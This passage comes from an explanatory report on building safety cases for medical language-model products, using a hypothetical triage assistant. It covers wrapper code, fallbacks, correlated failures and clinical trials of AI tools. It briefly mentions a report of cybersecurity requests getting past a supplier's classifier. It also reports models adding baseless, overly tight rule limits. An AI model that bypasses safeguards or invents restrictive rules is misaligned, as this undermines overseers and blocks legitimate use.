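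A triage assistant built on Fable 5 in June could therefore have sent many patients' messages to a model that its integrator had never tested. In August, most such messages would have gone to Fable 5 again. Pinning the main model to one release would not have prevented either change, because the classifier runs before the main model. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful content, but it published no miss rate.

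Anthropic had already retrained another of Fable 5's classifiers in June, after a report that some cybersecurity requests could get past it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new version blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This is reasonable for a supplier worried about a catastrophic attack. An integrator whose patients need quick answers might prefer a different balance, but it cannot change the threshold. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*,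 2026).

Government testers examined both versions of the cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extremely strong. An integrator can cite that judgement in a safety case, but only for the hazard the testers examined. The integrator rarely sees the test cases, the cases the safeguards missed or the reasons for a threshold. But it can ask its supplier for a software-readable signal whenever a classifier blocks a message or passes it to another model, so that the product can send the patient straight to the nurse.

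## Rules in ordinary code around the model

The code that sends a patient to the nurse when a supplier's classifier blocks a message is part of the wrapper. The integrator writes the wrapper and can sometimes prove that it will work as intended, which nobody can yet do for a language model or its prompt. But the proof covers only what the code can measure, such as how long a patient has waited for a reply or whether a message contains the words "chest pain", and not whether the patient is having a heart attack.

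### What each kind of wrapper can guarantee

| Wrapper | What the integrator can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word or pattern filter | Every message with a listed phrase triggers the action | The patient uses other words or misspells the phrase |
| Fixed output format | Only an allowed value gets through | The value is allowed and wrong |
| Limit on a number or an action | The number stays in its range, or the forbidden action never happens | The harm comes from something within the limit |
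| Runtime monitor (code that checks the product while it runs) | A condition that the code can measure raises an alarm | The dangerous condition is not one that code can measure |
| Switch to a simple fallback | After an alarm, simple and well-tested code or a person takes over | No alarm sounds, or the fallback is unsafe too |

An integrator can enforce a format in two ways. The code can reject any output that does not fit and call the model again. If the integrator controls how the system draws tokens, the code can also exclude every token that would break the format, so that the model can only produce "emergency", "soon" or "routine". The second method always gives a rating, even if the most probable output was "I can't tell from this message", so it can hide a useful warning. The integrator should add a fourth value for uncertain cases and have the code send those patients to the nurse.

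Experiments can measure how much harm rules in ordinary code prevent, as Cartagena and Teixeira's did for blocked tool calls. When a rule limits a number, the integrator can also prove that the limit holds.

### A limit that holds whatever the model does

Suppose the triage assistant also decides how many hours a patient can wait for a call from the nurse, and the health service wants nobody to wait more than four. The model outputs a number *u*, and one line of code replaces it with

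*y* = max(0, min(4, *u*)).

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula of this kind and calls the operation *clamping*. The proof that it works is short. The smaller of 4 and *u* is at most 4. The result *y* is the larger of that number and 0, so *y* is at least 0 and at most 4.

The proof doesn't depend on where *u* came from, so the limit still holds if the integrator rewrites the prompt, the supplier replaces the model, or an attacker controls every word of the output. If the same limit were only a rule in the prompt, the integrator would need to run about 3,000 tests of each new model without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

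The proof makes assumptions about everything around that line of code. First, *u* must be a number. Most programming languages have a special value meaning "not a number", which some versions of min and max let through, so the code must reject it first. Every waiting time must also pass through this line. If the model can write to the nurse's queue by another route, such as a tool call, the limit does not apply there. Nothing may change the code or the figure 4 while the product is running, and the queue must treat the result as hours. The nurse must then call within the time shown. Finally, four hours must be short enough to prevent the harm. It is far too long for a heart attack, so a patient could die even if the assistant obeyed the limit.

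A limit on each output may also be too weak when harm builds up over several outputs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not yet broken the rule against hitting walls, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore count a state as safe only if the system can keep obeying the rule from there.

A painkiller pump has the same problem. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes pumps that let patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump as a whole has to be safe. Suppose the pump limits each press to 1 milligram. Twenty presses in an hour would each obey that limit but could together be fatal. The code therefore needs to track the total *S* given in the past hour and keep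 it within an hourly maximum *M*. If the patient requests a dose *u*, the pump gives the smaller of *u* and *M* − *S*. The new total is then at most *S* + (*M* − *S*) = *M*, however often the patient presses. This proof needs one more assumption than the first, that the record of past doses is correct even after somebody restarts the pump.

Researchers have begun to check longer plans in a similar way. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime checks for vehicles concern immediate dangers such as collisions. The framework instead checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. The triage assistant needs a similar check because it could keep asking reasonable questions and never reach a rating. The wrapper can count the questions and pass the patient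 to the nurse after the eighth.

### Switching to something simpler

A product that blocks a bad output needs something to put in its place. Sha illustrates this with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers have proved it correct. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program first, with three safeguards. The program can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, simple code goes through the list once to check that the items are in order. A timer stops the program if it takes too long. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list.

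The final list is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program. The proof requires that the unverified part cannot corrupt the rest, and that the verified part gets to run in time and works despite the faults the designers allowed for.

Sha had developed this idea for control systems with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, under the name *Simplex architecture*. In factories and aircraft, code can predict whether a command will keep the machine in a state from which a simple controller could still recover, even though it often cannot tell whether the command is the best one. If the machine will stay in such a state, the system allows the command. Otherwise, it switches to the simple controller. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller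 uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, prefer backups that work differently from the main system but meet the same basic need, as an oxygen mask does when an aircraft cabin loses pressure. They explain that running several copies of one program and taking a majority vote is no substitute, because the copies share every design error. Voting also makes upgrades awkward, because a new version on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, while a faulty version on the majority brings the system down.

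A system of this type saved a student pilot in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues recount how he passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to pull up. The automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could predict a crash from height, speed and terrain, without having to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

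Aviation has a standard for such systems, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, for functions not developed to normal aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products and machine learning. A *safety monitor* detects misbehaviour, a switch disconnects the untrusted function, and a *recovery function* takes over. Only these three parts have to meet the level of assurance set by the safety assessment, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the untrusted function.

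This arrangement would solve one of an integrator's worst problems by letting the integrator replace a withdrawn model and keep this part of its safety case. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the proof when the untrusted part changes, because the proof does not depend on that part. ASTM likewise revised its standard to allow upgrades after certification with little change to the approval.

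The benefit extends only to failures that the monitor can detect. ASTM defines a system's coverage as the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery function work. The triage assistant can recover by sending the patient to the nurse, which is a good response for many purposes. Its monitor can detect a missing reply, an invalid rating, a ninth question or a listed phrase, but not a valid rating that is wrong, such as "routine" for a man with an aching jaw.

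### Why code cannot confirm that there is no emergency

Sorting suits this method because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it. A few lines of code can test that each item is no smaller than the one before. But checking the statement "This patient is not having an emergency" takes the same medical judgement as rating the patient in the first place.

Word lists are hard to get right partly because language has no exact boundary between emergencies and other complaints. A programmer can add "aching jaw" and then "sore jaw" to the list, but another user will write that it hurts to chew, which usually means a bad tooth. A longer list catches more emergencies but also flags more toothaches, and its author never knows which phrases are still missing.

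The message may also contain too little information for anyone to judge. Suppose two men both write "My chest feels tight after moving furniture", but one has a strained muscle and the other is having a heart attack. Code that looks only at the message must give both men the same rating, so it will be wrong about one of them, as would a doctor who saw only the message. The assistant can ask more questions, but two patients can give the same answers to those too. An integrator can therefore claim at most a low failure rate for this safety function.

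Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish systems by whether the guard relies on AI for its information. If an AI-controlled drone has to stay inside a certain area, an ordinary navigation system can determine its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. They call such a system *assuredly guarded*. A self-driving car is different, because a guard that checks for pedestrians depends on an AI system to recognise them. Engineers can verify the guard's calculations, but the guard cannot protect a pedestrian who is missing from its data.

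One example of bad data comes from the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then changed its classification of her several times, between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted her path.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the product's purpose or setting to allow simpler guards. For instance, a driverless shuttle bus with its own track does not need to recognise other traffic. The triage assistant could start with ten yes-or-no questions answered by pressing a button, such as "Do you have pain in your chest, arm, neck or jaw?" The integrator can then prove that every "yes" leads to the nurse. But safety still depends on patients answering correctly, and a man who thinks he has toothache may press "no" because he assumes the question is about his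 heart. The questions also make the service less like a conversation, and conversation may have been the reason for using a language model.

Code can still guarantee help for some patients without any medical judgement, as the age rule does for everyone over 60.

### A second model as the check

A second language model can make the judgement that code cannot. It might read the finished conversation and raise the rating if anything suggests an emergency. This would probably catch some of the first model's misses, but both models might still miss the same emergencies. The integrator also could no longer make a claim that holds whatever the model does, because the claim would depend on test results for one release and one group of patients.

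Dividing the work between two models does not reduce the testing either. Suppose the first model under-rates 1 emergency in 100, and the integrator wants to show that the second misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those. The integrator needs 299 under-rated emergencies, and the second model must catch them all. Collecting them takes about 29,900 emergencies, or 20 months at 50 a day. Testing the whole product directly for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take just as long.

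The integrator can still add a second model without losing the guarantees it already has. Let each safeguard give a rating from 1 (routine) to 3 (emergency), and let the product use the highest:

final rating = max(model, word list, second model).

The final rating can never be lower than the word list's, by the same reasoning as in the proof about waiting times. The second model can add alarms, some of them false, but however bad it is, it cannot cancel an alarm from the word list. If the integrator lets the second model lower the list's rating to reduce false alarms, a listed phrase no longer guarantees an alarm.

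### Two safeguards that miss the same patients

Even a simple word list and a language model can fail together. Suppose the model under-rates 1 emergency in 100. The list misses 1 in 1,000 of the cases it was written for, perhaps because of spelling mistakes. If the two fail independently, both miss the same patient in

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

of emergencies. With 50 emergencies a day, that is one patient every five and a half years.

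The list's figure, however, comes from messages with the kind of wording its authors expected. Suppose a tenth of the emergencies that the model under-rates use words that are not on the list. The list misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the others, so the joint rate is

1/100 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 1/990.

The service now misses a patient about every 20 days, a hundred times as often as before, even though neither safeguard does worse on its own test.

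| Share of under-rated emergencies with wording the list lacks | Emergencies that both miss | At 50 emergencies a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | One every 5½ years |
| 1% | 1 in 9,100 | One every 6 months |
| 10% | 1 in 990 | One every 20 days |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | One every 4 days |

Improving the list for the cases it already covers hardly helps. If the list caught every misspelling, the rate in the third row would fall only from 1 in 990 to 1 in 1,000, whereas halving the share of unfamiliar wordings would nearly halve the rate. The integrator should therefore collect the emergencies that the model under-rates and run the list on those alone.

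The list may catch more of the model's misses than it would if the two failed independently. If a patient writes "I have chest pain but I'm sure it's nothing", the reassurance may lower the model's rating, but the list matches "chest pain" regardless of the rest. If most of the model's misses are of this kind, the list will catch nearly all of them. But if the model mostly misses people who describe their symptoms in unusual ways, the list will probably miss them too.

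The classic evidence on such failures comes from ordinary software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions from one specification and combining the outputs by vote. This method, called *N-version programming*, assumes that programs written separately also fail separately. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

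Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

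Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million cases, so if their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures for that pair would have been less than one. A designer who tested the two programs separately would not have discovered this overlap.

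The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. An unusual description of a heart attack may likewise be hard for a language model, a second model and the author of a word list.

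Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse these critics of misrepresenting it. The original paper acknowledges that it covers only one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. It concludes that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, which leaves open the possibility that they are still more reliable than one. In more than three quarters of the pairs with one program from each university, the two programs never failed on the same test case, but nobody could have known in advance which pairs those would be.

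Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the question is topical again because language models make it easy to write many versions of a program. Versions from one model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Designers can also use disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that runs two programs and turns the signals red if their results differ. The triage assistant could send a patient to the nurse whenever two models give different ratings. This works less well for triage than for Knight and Leveson's interceptor programs. Each of those produced 241 results per case, so two faulty programs would often differ on at least one. A triage model gives only one rating per patient, so two models that both miss a heart attack may both answer "routine".

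Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different components usually make a system more reliable, although, as Butler and Finelli argued, tests cannot confirm that very rare failures are independent. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on an earlier paper by Sha, Foo concludes that a simple, dependable core for the critical functions improves reliability more than the degree of diversity does. For the triage integrator, that would mean working on the yes-or-no questions and the route to the nurse before paying for a third model.

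### When a model writes the rules

An integrator might let a language model write or update the wrapper's rules, since the result is ordinary code that engineers can read and test. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simulated self-driving system. The rules predict from measurements such as speed and distance whether the car will stay in its lane. A *grammar* restricts the form of the rules to comparisons between numbers and variables, joined by "and" or "or".

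The starting rule came from an older automated method and gave the wrong prediction for 27 of 198 simulated runs. For each wrong prediction, a program looked for the smallest change to the measurements that would reverse the outcome. Eight language models or settings then received the rule, the grammar and these pairs of cases, and were told to change the rule as little as possible. All eight produced rules that matched all 198 runs.

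Despite their perfect scores, the new rules differed greatly in quality. Experts judged whether each condition in the rules had a basis in the system's data and its intended conditions of use. All of GPT-5 Thinking's conditions passed, but only a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did, although the experts gave Claude's explanation of its changes full marks for clarity. A typical fault was changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" with no evidence for the 8. The models tended to tighten limits, and Gaaloul and colleagues warn that this can restrict normal operation unnecessarily. The rules were also scored on the same 198 runs used to revise them, so the scores do not show that the rules would predict new runs.

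An example in the paper shows how a rule can fit its data and still make little sense. The original rule predicts success when the vehicle ahead is less than 5 units away and the car is moving. In one run the car failed at a distance of 4.2, while in a similar case it succeeded at 4.0. The model therefore changes the limit to 4.1. The new rule agrees with both cases and obeys the grammar, but it predicts success for cars that follow closely and makes no prediction for those that keep more distance, even though keeping more distance is normally safer.

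The grammar was only an instruction in the prompt, backed by a list of allowed symbols. One setting of DeepSeek returned its rule inside an extra pair of brackets, which broke the required structure. Gaaloul and colleagues plan to add a parser, a program that rejects any rule with the wrong form. It would catch the brackets but not the baseless 8. The study covers only one driving system and one starting rule, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

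The same thing could happen to the age rule. If the assistant missed a heart attack in a man of 58, a model might change "over 60" to "over 57". The new rule would match every recorded case but have no medical justification. Somebody with medical knowledge has to approve the new age limit, and the integrator has to test it on patients whose records the model did not see.

### False alarms, blocked use and delay

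Guards that engineers can verify tend to be crude. The word list, for example, sends a patient to the nurse for writing "My chest pain clinic is on Tuesday". Using different kinds of checks helps to catch different emergencies, but it can also produce different false alarms. Suppose three checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 950 daily conversations that are not emergencies. The nurse gets about 48 extra cases a day if the checks all flag the same conversations, and about 142 if they all flag different ones. At six minutes each, 142 cases take about 14 hours.

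Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that recognises a cardboard box on the road and prepares to drive over it. Its simple emergency system can detect only that something is in the way, so it brakes hard. They would add a middle layer that changes lanes early enough to keep the emergency system from reacting. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, with a limiting system between normal control and emergency shutdown. The middle layer does not need a proof, because the emergency system still works if the middle layer fails.

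In triage, the middle layer could be a fixed question. When the list matches "chest pain", the wrapper displays "Do you have this pain now?" and sends the patient to the nurse unless he presses "no". This would resolve most of the confusion about clinic appointments without letting a model cancel an alarm. It would also add a way to fail, since a patient whose pain has just eased may press "no".

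Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple guards, each for a narrow range of conditions. The triage assistant could use one word list for small children and another for pregnant women, for whom a headache with blurred vision is an urgent warning sign. Each list could be shorter and cause fewer false alarms than one list for everybody. The code that chooses between them must be as dependable as the lists, so it should use a date of birth or a ticked box rather than the model's inference about who is writing.

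Hard limits can block correct decisions too. A patient who has taken opioids for years may need more morphine than a pump's standard maximum allows. If the hospital lets a nurse raise the limit, the patient gets adequate pain relief, but the guarantee then depends on the nurse's judgement.

Ordinary code adds almost no delay. Running the word list before the model can even save time, because the advice to call an ambulance can then appear immediately. A second model adds the time of another call, and if it has to approve the reply, the patient sees nothing until it has finished. A timer limits the wait, but the fallback can start only when the timer runs out, so an integrator that allows 20 seconds for the model should count them as part of the response time in an emergency.

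The fallback also needs enough capacity. If the supplier's service goes down, the timer will work as designed and send all 1,000 of the day's patients to a nurse who expected a small fraction of them. The integrator needs a different fallback for that case, such as a fixed page that lists the main warning signs, tells anyone who has them to call an ambulance, and gives everyone else a telephone number.

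## Simulated use and field trials

Ordinary code can guarantee that a flagged patient reaches the nurse, but not that the patient will mention his aching jaw or that the nurse will notice when the model's advice is wrong. Researchers investigate such problems either by sending realistic written cases to the finished product or by studying what happens when people use it.

### Written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Like the triage assistant, it advises people on how urgently they need care, with no clinician in between. But OpenAI develops its own model, whereas the triage assistant's integrator does not.

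*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test based on 30 medical scenarios, which the researchers wrote in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, for a total of 960 responses. Each response had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors decided which levels were correct, and for half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers only the other half, which had a single correct level.

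| Correct level | Responses | Rated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

All 33 of the wrong responses in the last row told an emergency patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses come from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so they don't show that ChatGPT Health misses 52 per cent of emergencies in real use. The product under-rated 28 of 32 asthma cases and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis cases. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-rated none of 128 cases. The miss rate over all six scenarios is 17 per cent, and it would have been different with other scenarios.

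The 128 correct responses are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only four scenarios, each tested in 32 variants. If the responses were independent, they would support a miss rate below about 2.3 per cent for emergencies of that sort. But if each scenario counts as one test, four passes are compatible with a product that fails on half of all kinds of emergency.

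The study is more useful for finding faults than for estimating a failure rate. In one response to the asthma scenario, the product mentioned raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that breathing is failing, but discounted the danger partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the product recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. An integrator can test its own product for this weakness by writing cases about other illnesses that worsen over several hours.

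The experiment also tested whether reassurance would lower the triage assistant's ratings. In cases with two acceptable levels, a remark from friends or family that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed ratings from 3 to 13 per cent. However, only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the ratings that changed after such a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The remarks seem to have made borderline ratings less stable without consistently lowering them. They had no significant effect in cases with one correct level.

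A banner with the number of a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested more scenarios of this kind, for a total of 14 versions, 10 of which never produced the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one, although having a method usually signals greater danger.

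An integrator could make such a banner more predictable with a word list, though the list would miss some wordings. The integrator should also test the banner separately from the urgency rating, because a correct rating does not show that the patient saw the telephone number.

### Cases with a user

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave the product complete, well-written information and required it to answer with a single level. They argue that it would probably perform worse in real use, and cite controlled studies in which people left out symptoms or misapplied correct advice. It could also perform better in some cases, since a conversation allows follow-up questions, and only a test with users can settle whether it does better or worse.

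In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
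|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models alone missed about 1 condition in 20, but the people using them missed about 2 in 3, a gap that a developer who tested only the models would not have found. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict these failures either (Bean and colleagues), so an integrator cannot assume that a language model playing the patient can replace volunteers. The volunteers were themselves acting out a written case, and somebody in real pain may behave differently.

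A correct rating from the triage assistant is not enough to ensure that a patient gets care. Suppose it rates 999 of 1,000 emergencies correctly, but 1 in 10 of the patients it tells to call an ambulance decides to wait. About 100 of the 1,000 patients then go without urgent care. A test on recorded messages would find the one wrong rating but not the patients who waited. The integrator needs to follow up some patients to learn what they did, and may have to reword the advice even though the ratings are accurate.

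### Two assessments of the first AI Consult

The evidence is richer for products that professionals use, mostly because of Penda's AI Consult. Penda's own quality team audited the first version, the one with a button, on 100 randomly chosen cases and scored each output from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to score. According to Korom and colleagues, 64 of the others scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, so the team found no unsafe output. By the rule for a run without failures, this result is compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 3 per cent.

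A larger review of the same version was less favourable. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan doctors assess the tool's advice in 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The doctors found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 per cent), and classed 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem. Some errors came from local abbreviations. In one case the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

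Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two assessments. If 7.8 per cent of outputs had been unsafe by the audit team's standard, the probability of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,200. If only the major concerns counted as unsafe, which occurred in 2.5 per cent of consultations, the probability would have been 8 per cent. The audit team may therefore have counted only concerns that the later reviewers would have called major.

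The samples also differed, because the later review covered only the most detailed of the tool's four prompts. That prompt returned several paragraphs, which gave it more chances to include a bad suggestion. Clinicians preferred a one-paragraph summary, and the detailed prompt accounted for 15 per cent of the tool's use from February to the start of October 2024 (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*).

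The figure of 7.8 per cent is also uncertain. One reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they considered many of them matters of judgement. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Penda recruited the reviewers, and some of its staff were among the researchers, so the review was not fully independent. An integrator should define an unsafe output, with examples, before anyone starts to count. Otherwise, two safety cases for the same version could report unsafe output rates of zero and 8 per cent.

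Clinicians rated the responses even more favourably than Penda's audit did. Obong'o and colleagues report that clinicians rated 31 per cent of the responses, and that 99.5 per cent of those ratings were a thumbs up. In an overlapping period, reviewers found 7.8 per cent of outputs harmful. The figures do not strictly contradict each other, because a clinician may reasonably approve of a long answer that contains one bad suggestion. But an integrator that relied on the clinicians' ratings to detect errors would have concluded that almost nothing was wrong.

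### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the second version, which runs in the background of every visit, from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

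In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking histories, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 per cent of visits with the tool and about 35 per cent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 and 57 per cent respectively.

These are good results, but they are based on the notes, and the tool also changes how clinicians write notes. By the end of the study, the typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The doctors could judge only what the clinician had written, so a fuller note can make the same care look better. This may explain some of the improvement in histories. It is less likely to explain a change of drug, which appears in the record even when the note is short.

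The study did not show that patients recovered better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 per cent of patients answered the calls. Patients' reactions can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (8 per cent compared with 12 per cent), presumably because they had got the medicines they wanted.

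### A randomised trial

The best evidence about patients comes from a trial that enrolled 9,691 people between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the second version of AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Neither the patients nor the researchers who telephoned them on days 3 and 14 knew which group the clinician was in. Six Kenyan family doctors decided which patients had suffered a *treatment failure*, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis.

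The trial is more independent of the product's makers than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. But two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2 per cent) and in 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0 per cent). The *odds* of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not. Dividing the odds with the tool by the odds without it gives an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly worse for the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers obtained an odds ratio of 0.77, better for the tool, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

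The reversal probably happened because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If clinics like Zimmerman had more treatment failures for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

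| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. The adjustment in the real trial compares similar groups, so 0.77 is the better estimate. Separate estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. Counts of failures in each clinic would confirm it.

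Neither figure shows that the tool helped, because the confidence interval includes 1. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it was too small to confirm a modest benefit. The trial is more informative about average harm, because the result makes a large increase in failures unlikely. However, even one extra failure per 1,000 would mean 400 more a year at Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

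The notes improved again. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness were about 1.7 times as high for clinicians with the tool. In a secondary result that might be a warning, clinicians with the tool classed fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, 50 per cent compared with 54 per cent. The researchers suggest that the tool had recognised some patients as already diabetic. That is possible, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the trial made many secondary comparisons without correcting for their number.

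### What the absence of serious harm supports

During the trial, 27 patients went into hospital and 6 died. Reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of these events. If each of the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool counts as an independent test, the tool could still cause serious harm to as many as about 1 in 1,560 patients.

The patients were not quite independent, because each clinician saw about 90 of them and a clinician who trusts bad advice may do so repeatedly. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 1.5 of these patients would provide about as much information as one independent patient. Under that assumption, the limit rises to about 1 in 1,040.

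The limit also depends on whether the reviewers attributed every event correctly. They could recognise harm from a wrong drug that the tool had recommended, but harm from a green tick on a visit where the clinician had overlooked something is harder to recognise, because the clinician might have made the same mistake without the tool. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because it counts every death and hospital admission, whatever the cause. In the group with the tool, 14 patients had such an event, compared with 17 in the other group. With so few events, the adjusted odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.30 to 1.94, so a near doubling of the odds remains possible. The researchers report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events.

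The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral when they arrived. This was reasonable, since obtaining consent should not delay emergency care. But it means the trial provides little evidence about the most urgent cases, which matter most for a triage product.

The paper's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says the trial shows AI "can be integrated safely" into clinical work. The warning is closer to what the numbers support, because although nobody found a safety problem, the trial could have missed serious harm to 1 patient in 2,000.

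### Clinicians as a safeguard

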